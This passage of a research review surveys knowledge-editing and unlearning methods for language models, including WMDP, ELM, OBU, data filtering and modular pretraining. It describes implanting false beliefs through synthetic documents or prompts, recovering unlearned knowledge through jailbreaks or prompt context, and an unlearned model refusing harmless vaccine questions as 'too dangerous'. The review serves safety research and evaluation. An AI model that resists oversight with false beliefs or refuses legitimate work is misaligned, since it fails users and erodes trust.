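4. An ordinary editing method makes the original and implied edits together.

Suppose an edit changes who someone's father is. One rule is that a person's mother is the father's spouse, so the program queries the model for the new father's spouse and adds an edit that makes that spouse the mother.

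The next table shows the results on RippleEdits for Llama 3 8B. MEMIT-Merge is a version of MEMIT that handles multiple edits to the same subject better.

| Score | MEMIT | MEMIT with ChainEdit | MEMIT-Merge | MEMIT-Merge with ChainEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original edit | 99.8% | 90.0% | 98.8% | 98.2% |
| Logical generalisation | 18.6% | 58.7% | 19.3% | 61.5% |
| Compositionality | 34.3% | 37.4% | 33.2% | 39.5% |
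| Relation specificity | 38.0% | 41.9% | 40.1% | 39.6% |

Logical generalisation tripled, while the other scores changed much less. The researchers had mined rules for the relations in RippleEdits, so the gain shows mainly that the rules covered the questions and isn't evidence that the model became better at working out consequences. Even when the question supplied the intermediate fact, MEMIT-Merge without ChainEdit scored only 33% on logical generalisation, so missing background knowledge wasn't the main obstacle.

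Some edits have more than one possible set of consequences. If an edit makes two people siblings, either one's father could become the father of both. ChainEdit can store both options and leave the choice to the user, much as AGM leaves such choices to a selection function.

For a concept hierarchy, the program would need a rule such as "if birds have a property, so does each kind of bird", and that rule would produce thousands of edits. Making many edits at once lowers scores somewhat. On a small Qwen2.5 model, going from 2 to 100 original edits at once reduced logical generalisation from 61% to 52% and success on the original edits from 98% to 92%.

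### Holding neighbouring facts in place

The unlearning method in *GONE*, called NEDS, tries to stop spill by training the model to keep facts close to the target. It minimises

L_forget + λ · Σ L_anchor

where L_forget is NPO's objective for the target, and each L_anchor is the ordinary training error on one neighbouring fact, called an anchor. A program takes nearby facts from a knowledge graph and chooses the ten most similar in meaning to the target. The weight λ sets how much the anchors count.

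The researchers compared NEDS with plain NPO on facts from Wikidata. All the scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Score | Llama 3 8B, NPO | Llama 3 8B, NEDS | Mistral 7B, NPO | Mistral 7B, NEDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting the target | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Forgetting on chained questions | 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Forgetting on reversed questions | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
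| Keeping other facts | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.84 |

On Llama, NEDS forgot more than NPO and kept less, which is the opposite of what anchors are meant to do. On Mistral, NEDS kept more, but its learning rate was one-fifth of NPO's, and this gentler training could explain some of the difference.

A further experiment tested whether the choice of anchors matters, but the result is inconclusive. Replacing 80% of them with random facts left retention almost unchanged (0.89, compared with 0.88). However, the score for forgetting the target was below 0.1 in both cases, compared with 1.00 in the main results. Because the model forgot so little, there may have been little damage for any anchors to prevent.

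NEDS did worse on RWKU, a test about real people. Accuracy on neighbouring facts fell from 91% to 58%, while with NPO it fell only to 87%. The paper attributes the drop to the close connections between those facts and the target. But the retain set in that experiment came from tests of general ability, so it may have included no neighbouring facts to help the model preserve them.

### Grouping narrower concepts in image generators

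In image generators, erasing a general concept such as "vehicle" has little effect on how they draw cars. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses the opposite problem of erasing many narrower concepts without losing the general one. After other methods erased 30 kinds of bird or 30 celebrities, the generator sometimes could no longer draw a coherent bird or person.

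They use a language model to group the targets under a more general concept, such as macaws, jays and bald eagles under "bird". Each group shares one add-on, which changes a layer's output for an input h from Wh to

Wh + ABh

Before training, they choose B so that it ignores the directions that represent "bird". For a prompt about birds in general, Bh is close to zero, so the output hardly changes. Training adjusts only A, to suppress the birds on the list. AlphaEdit protects its sample of facts in much the same way.

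One method that builds on MACE erased 30 objects, 30 celebrities and four pornographic concepts together from Stable Diffusion. A classifier still recognised the erased objects in 4% of pictures, compared with 9% for MACE. It recognised other objects, which should have been unaffected, in 65% of pictures, compared with 51% for MACE. The method's pictures of general concepts also matched their prompts slightly better than MACE's (26.1 against 25.5 on a standard score).

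Most of the protection for general concepts may come from keeping B fixed rather than from choosing its directions. The score for general concepts was 25.2 with an ordinary trainable add-on, 26.1 with a fixed random B, and 26.2 with the specially chosen B. The special choice helped more with the retained celebrities and objects.

This method doesn't automatically extend an erasure from "bird" to macaws, because someone has to list the macaws. Its creators also expect it to work less well when the targets share no general concept.

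### Training on documents and stating facts in the prompt

Synthetic-document training fine-tunes a model on generated documents, such as invented news articles, textbook passages and scripts, that all treat the new fact as true. It did best in Slocum and colleagues' comparison, and the trained models represented the fact internally much like genuine knowledge.

One likely reason for its success is that such documents also cover the consequences of the change. An invented article about birds losing the ability to fly would probably mention sparrows on the ground and changes at airports. Training on it teaches the model some of these consequences directly, as ChainEdit does with its rules.

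The main drawback is that each new fact, or set of facts, needs its own documents and training. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train only once. They generated about 10,000 false facts and hundreds of documents for each, then trained Qwen3 8B on every document with its fact stated in a special field of the prompt. Afterwards, a user can put a new fact in that field without more training. The goal is to test how models behave when they believe something false about their situation.

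An answer counted as a success if the model acted on the fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions about facts not seen in training, the original model succeeded 9% of the time. The success rate rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

The original model scored only 9% partly because it almost always cited the prompt when it went along with a fact, and this counted as a failure. Citing the prompt is harmless if a developer only wants the right answers about sparrows. Ordinary in-context editing, which already did better than most weight edits on RippleEdits and TAXI, may therefore be more useful than the score suggests.

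The trained model also used new facts in harder tasks, including estimates that depended on a fact only through several steps. On some of these tasks, it did nearly as well as models trained on documents about that one fact. It gave up the fact more easily than those models did when a user challenged it or asked a question that assumed the opposite, but it could still mostly tell real things from invented ones, an ability those models lost.

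Sutradhar and Roger also tried to reduce over-propagation. In some training examples, the special field contained a fact irrelevant to the request, and the correct response was the original model's ordinary answer, so the model would learn when to leave a fact out.

### What would it take to spare an exception?

Suppose an edit is meant to make a model say that birds burrow instead of fly, while it still says that ostriches run. There appear to be no results for any of these methods on a case like this. Each could in principle leave the model's answer about ostriches unchanged, but only with additional information.

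| Method | How ostriches could keep running | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the most affected facts | Retrain "ostriches run" | The method would also retrain "sparrows fly" |
| DMLE | Leave ostriches out of the edited instances | The researchers excluded rules with many conditions, so the method is untested on them |
| ChainEdit | Add a condition to the rule that skips ostriches | A "usually true" rule applies to every match |
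| NEDS | Use "ostriches run" as an anchor | Choosing anchors by similarity could also select "sparrows fly" |
| Grouping under a general concept | Leave ostriches off the list | Every other bird has to be on it |
| Synthetic documents | Describe ostriches that still run | The other documents may still affect ostriches |
| Stating facts in the prompt | State the exception too | The user has to know the exception |

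ChainEdit recognises the problem with rules that hold only under certain conditions, and suggests conditional rules as future work. The paper's own example shows the need for them, since the rule that a mother is the father's spouse gives the wrong answer if the new father has remarried.

Gradient similarity is unlikely to solve the problem by itself. "Sparrows fly" and "ostriches run" both describe how a kind of bird moves, so an edit to how birds move could easily affect both. Even if their gradients differed, the difference might reflect wording or how often people write about each bird, rather than which one is an exception.

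The model could supply some of the missing information. Before the edit, a program could ask it how each kind of bird moves and list those that don't fly separately. The program could then edit the ordinary birds and use the exceptions as anchors. This would miss any exception that the model fails to identify. Birds that both fly and swim, such as ducks, would also need a separate decision, because the edit doesn't specify whether they should stop swimming.

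## Can hazardous knowledge be removed without losing the harmless knowledge around it?

Hazardous knowledge is harder to specify than a concept like cephalopods because no single name covers it. Developers want a model that can't help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or attack a power grid, but can still explain vaccines to a student and help an engineer secure a server. Refusal training can't guarantee this, because a jailbreak may still extract the hazardous knowledge.

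According to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), removing hazardous abilities would improve safety, but the methods available at the time often failed to remove them reliably and could damage knowledge worth keeping.

### What WMDP stands in for

Publishing a test made of real weapons instructions would help attackers. Li and colleagues therefore built WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) from multiple-choice questions about knowledge that leads up to, borders on or forms part of the dangerous material. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of over $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

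| Level of knowledge | Biology | Computer security | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Basic cell biology | What ransomware is | Keep |
| Specialist | Expert-level virology | Groundwork for finding software flaws | Remove (WMDP tests this level) |
| Directly hazardous | Biological weapons | Attacks on critical infrastructure | Remove along with the specialist level |

One version has 1,520 questions on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry, though many studies use a smaller release. Li and colleagues mostly left out defensive knowledge, such as biosafety procedures, because removing it from a model would hurt legitimate users.

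To check their proxy, Li and colleagues used 122 biology questions that they had judged too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This is good evidence that the public questions track knowledge of more dangerous facts. It is weaker evidence of the ability to use those facts because, as Li and colleagues note, a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan.

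Clues in the answer options also affect the scores. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, compared with 25% for guessing at random. A model that used such clues would therefore score above 25% even if it had never learned the material. A model whose score falls to 25% after unlearning may have lost the ability to handle questions on the subject at all, as well as the facts.

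### A default with exceptions in both directions

The three levels look like a ladder from harmless to dangerous, but a developer's wishes are closer to the mollusc example:

- The model should normally keep its knowledge of biology.
- It should normally lose specialist knowledge of dangerous viruses.
- It should keep its knowledge of vaccines against those viruses.

Biology corresponds to molluscs in the earlier example, dangerous viruses to cephalopods and vaccines to the nautilus. The narrower instruction again takes priority, so knowledge of vaccines stays even though knowledge of dangerous viruses is removed. Vaccine research may also include a few laboratory details that would help an attacker, and these would be an exception to keeping knowledge of vaccines. A removal order is therefore a default with exceptions in both directions, and "forget virology" includes none of them. They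 aren't specified in RMU's forget and retain sets either, which may be why RMU lowered scores in introductory virology so sharply.

Giving priority to the more specific category can't settle every case. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that the knowledge needed to manufacture vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to develop biological weapons. Neither field contains the other, so neither is more specific. The shared knowledge belongs to both, just as Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican.

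Gene therapy uses viral vectors, which are viruses adapted to carry genes into cells. Li and colleagues judged that wide public access to knowledge about them would bring little benefit and could do harm, so 345 of the biology questions cover it. In chemistry, they measured hazardous knowledge but didn't try to unlearn it, because they weren't sure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general abilities. Other experts could reasonably have decided both cases differently.

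The right answer can also depend on who is asking. Details of a software flaw can help an engineer fix it or an attacker exploit it, so no single set of weights suits both. Li and colleagues suggest giving the unlearned model to ordinary users and the original to approved users, such as virologists and security professionals.

### The case against clean removal

*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between removing data and removing abilities. Someone's private details come from identifiable documents, so they are a fairly well-defined target. An ability comes from combining many pieces of knowledge, often from several subjects. A model could therefore forget every dangerous fact on a list and still rebuild the ability from harmless ones, for example by using ordinary programming knowledge to work out how to attack a program.

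As with deep unlearning, two harmless facts, A and B, can together imply a dangerous fact C. A developer who wants to keep both A and B could weaken the model's reasoning in general, but that would make the model much less useful. The developer could instead train the model not to combine A with B while leaving the rest of its reasoning intact. Neural networks tend to learn simple, general patterns, so such a narrow gap would be hard to create and probably easy to get around. The problem grows as models improve, because a better reasoner can reach C from more distant premises.

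Removal can weaken a model's safeguards too. According to Barez and colleagues, a model that no longer understands security flaws in detail may fail to recognise and avoid similar flaws elsewhere. A user can also supply the missing information in the prompt. The model can then reason about it, and *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) warns that its output might be the same as without unlearning.

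Barez and colleagues survey these problems but do not measure how often models rebuild lost abilities. Their argument gives strong reason to doubt that forgetting a list of facts makes a model safe, but weaker reason to doubt that it makes misuse harder. A person with little training may be unable to supply the missing steps or notice a wrong one, and even an expert would lose time. Attackers can often recover knowledge that unlearning has only suppressed, but this also takes effort. How much the extra effort reduces misuse depends on who the attackers are and what else they have access to.

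### ELM's results

ELM, which trains a model to write about a subject more like a novice, does well by the standard measures. The table shows Gandikota and colleagues' results for six models. Each cell gives the score before and after unlearning, and guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 64.4% → 29.7% | 44.3% → 27.2% | 58.5% → 56.6% |
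| Mistral 7B | 67.6% → 28.7% | 44.3% → 26.4% | 59.7% → 55.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.2% → 33.3% | 45.3% → 26.6% | 62.1% → 57.2% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 71.3% → 32.2% | 46.7% → 27.2% | 63.7% → 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.7% → 32.7% | 61.8% → 27.5% | 80.8% → 78.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 82.4% → 32.1% | 54.8% → 28.0% | 77.7% → 75.7% |

Scores on hazardous knowledge fell most of the way to the level of random guessing, while general-knowledge scores fell by about two points in four of the models and by four to five points in the other two. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, RMU removed less hazardous knowledge (the model still scored 46.2% on hazardous biology) and damaged general knowledge more (it scored 56.5% on MMLU), although Gandikota and colleagues chose RMU's settings for that model themselves.

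The MMLU average can hide losses close to the target, so Gandikota and colleagues also compared accuracy on related but harmless subjects separately, using Zephyr. ELM slightly lowered accuracy on the closest subjects, but by less than RMU did. The researchers list this damage to neighbouring concepts as one of ELM's limitations.

Some of their sample answers show what the damage can look like. When asked how a difference between two groups of viruses affects their use in vaccine development, the unlearned model called vaccine development "very crucial" and then wrote, "This sounds too dangerous to pursue". When asked about a viral protein's role in cancer, it began writing about computer viruses and video games. Gandikota and colleagues present these answers as examples of the method working, but a developer who wanted to protect vaccine and cancer research would consider them failures.

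### Testing the exceptions directly

A fairer test pairs each hazardous question with a harmless one from the same field. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, used 2,595 such pairs, and kept 519 of them for the final test. The method, OBU, runs the harmless training questions through the model and finds the main directions in its internal states. These directions, the columns of a matrix V, account for 95% of the states' total squared size. OBU then restricts the change ΔW in a layer's weights to the remaining directions:

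W′ = W + ΔW(I − VVᵀ)

If a state h lies entirely within the protected directions, W′h = Wh, so the layer's output stays the same. AlphaEdit similarly protects a sample of Wikipedia facts, but OBU draws its protected sample from knowledge closely related to the target.

The version of OBU below used a form of gradient ascent on hazardous cybersecurity text. The second column shows how often each model complied with hazardous requests instead of refusing them.

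| Model | Complied with hazardous requests | Hazardous cybersecurity questions | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 22.5% → 3.9% | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 30.6% → 23.3% | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 98.8% → 99.6% | 42.7% → 42.1% | 58.0% → 58.2% |
| Granite 4.2 3B | 78.0% → 66.9% | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% |

All four models still answered at least 99.8% of the harmless questions. Qwen had mostly learned to refuse hazardous questions rather than to forget the answers, since its multiple-choice score barely changed. Ronchetti draws the same conclusion. SmolLM3 hardly ever refused, before or after unlearning. Only Granite lost much hazardous knowledge, and its general knowledge score fell by 20 points. In every setting where the hazardous score dropped substantially, the general score dropped too.

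The score for harmless questions is also less reassuring than it seems, because it measures only whether the model answers. A model that had lost its knowledge of how vaccines work would still get full marks for a wrong explanation.

### Keeping the knowledge out of training

Developers can avoid unlearning by leaving hazardous material out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. A program flagged every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. A strict filter dropped all flagged documents, about 8% of the main training data and 9% of the data for the final phase. A milder filter treated the main data the same way, but in the final phase it passed flagged documents to a classifier, a small model trained to separate hazardous biology from other text. This reduced the share dropped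 in that phase to about 5%.

Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on hazardous biology. On hazardous biology questions that required judging each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance. They also withstood attempts to restore the missing knowledge for more than ten times as long as models whose safeguards were added after training.

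The effect on harmless knowledge is less clear. O'Brien and colleagues tested biology at high-school and college level but left out virology and medical genomics because those subjects overlap too much with the hazardous questions. These are also the subjects that a broad filter is most likely to damage. The filter removes whole documents, so the strict version would discard a paper about vaccines that contained two listed terms, along with all its harmless content. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they preferred to remove too much rather than too little and did not try to define where acceptable knowledge ends.

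Filtered models could still use hazardous information in the prompt, which supports the objection in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that controls access to its model could benefit from this by connecting the model to a specialist database for trusted users only.

They also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data, hoping the model would learn that instead. This often raised the model's scores on hazardous knowledge. They suspect the documents made the model familiar enough with biology to guess better, and that documents written one by one didn't form a coherent false picture. Slocum and colleagues had more success with documents written around a single new fact, so replacing a whole field of knowledge may be much harder.

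### Confining knowledge to separate weights

A filter has to identify hazardous text before training, but some of that text is scattered through harmless fields. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) shows this difficulty in models trained on Wikipedia, with all of biology as the knowledge to be removed. A weak filter removed only the articles classified as biology, while a strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science to catch the biology in them, and so lost the rest of their content.

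The paper's own method, Selective Gradient Masking, trains the model on all the data but directs what it learns from biology articles into a chosen set of weights, which the developer later erases. This gave a better trade-off between removing biology knowledge and keeping other knowledge than either filter did. Biology articles that nobody had labelled still mostly changed the chosen weights, so the method depends less on perfect labels.

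Roland and colleagues extend the idea to several fields at once with a method called GRAM. It adds a small module for each field to every layer of the model. When the training text is about virology, training always updates the virology module but updates the shared weights only some of the time. The developer can later switch each module on or off:

output = core(h) + m₁ · module₁(h) + m₂ · module₂(h) + …

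where h is the layer's input and each m is 1 or 0. A vaccine laboratory could use the model with its virology module, while the public uses the same model without it. This suits knowledge whose danger depends on the user better than permanent removal does.

The tests of GRAM covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With the module for one field switched off, the model performed much like one trained without that field, and the loss was harder to reverse than after ordinary unlearning. One GRAM training run replaced five separate runs with filtered data. GRAM matched filtering closely in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and removing a field had a larger effect in larger models.

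A smaller experiment with children's stories shows a limit of both GRAM and data filtering. Roland and colleagues measured a model's knowledge of a topic as the share of normal training needed to make equally good predictions. A model that had never seen stories about deadlines still reached 65% on this scale, and GRAM with its deadlines module off reached 61%. Presumably a model can learn most of what it needs to continue such a story from other stories. Virology probably has more content of its own, so the percentages won't carry over, but the result fits the argument that a model can partly rebuild a missing topic from what remains.

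GRAM also separates whole fields, so a user without the virology module loses harmless virology as well. Narrower modules might help, since the story experiment worked even with 20 topics. A developer would still have to decide where to put facts used in both vaccine research and weapons development.

### What developers use

O'Brien and colleagues cite precautions and warnings that leading developers announced in 2025. Anthropic activated stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution. Google DeepMind warned that later versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro might reach its critical level for helping novices cause harm. Several developers also mentioned filtering their training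 data, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result.

In 2026, Roland and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, listed refusal training, output filters and classifiers as standard methods. These restrict what reaches the user but leave the knowledge in the model. Filtering the training data aims to keep the knowledge out of the model, but outsiders lack the details to tell whether a developer's filter also removes vaccine research.

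### What a safety evaluation should test

An evaluation should start from written instructions for what knowledge to remove, including any exceptions, because the same answer can be right under one set of instructions and wrong under another. Experts could then write questions for each part of the instructions.

| What to test | Example | Right result |
|---|---|---|
| Subconcepts | Narrower hazardous topics that the forget set doesn't name | Forgotten |
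| Premises | Hazardous tasks that require combining facts the model may keep | The model can't complete them |
| Siblings | Introductory virology, or the biology of harmless microbes | Unchanged |
| Protected exceptions | Vaccine research, biosafety, repairing software flaws | Unchanged |
| Hazardous details in harmless fields | The few laboratory details that the order excludes | Forgotten |

Each row needs its own score, because an average or a curve like RippleBench's could hide a complete loss of vaccine knowledge.

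Testers should check that the model still answers questions about the knowledge it was meant to keep, and that its answers are correct. When they test for the removed knowledge, they should ask for written answers as well as multiple-choice ones, because the model may make something up, and an invented answer about laboratory safety could get a legitimate user hurt.

The premises are the hardest part to test, because publishing a list of harmless facts that add up to something dangerous would itself be dangerous. Trusted experts could run these tests privately and release only the scores, much as Li and colleagues did with their 122 sensitive questions.

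Testers also need to know how much harmless knowledge to expect a model to lose. Retraining a large model for comparison usually costs too much, but O'Brien and colleagues have released matching models trained with and without filtering. Researchers could apply an unlearning method to the unfiltered model and compare it with the filtered one on each row of the table. If the unlearned model knew less about vaccines than the filtered one, the method would have removed more harmless knowledge than filtering did. The filtered model is an imperfect standard because the filter may have removed some harmless vaccine papers.
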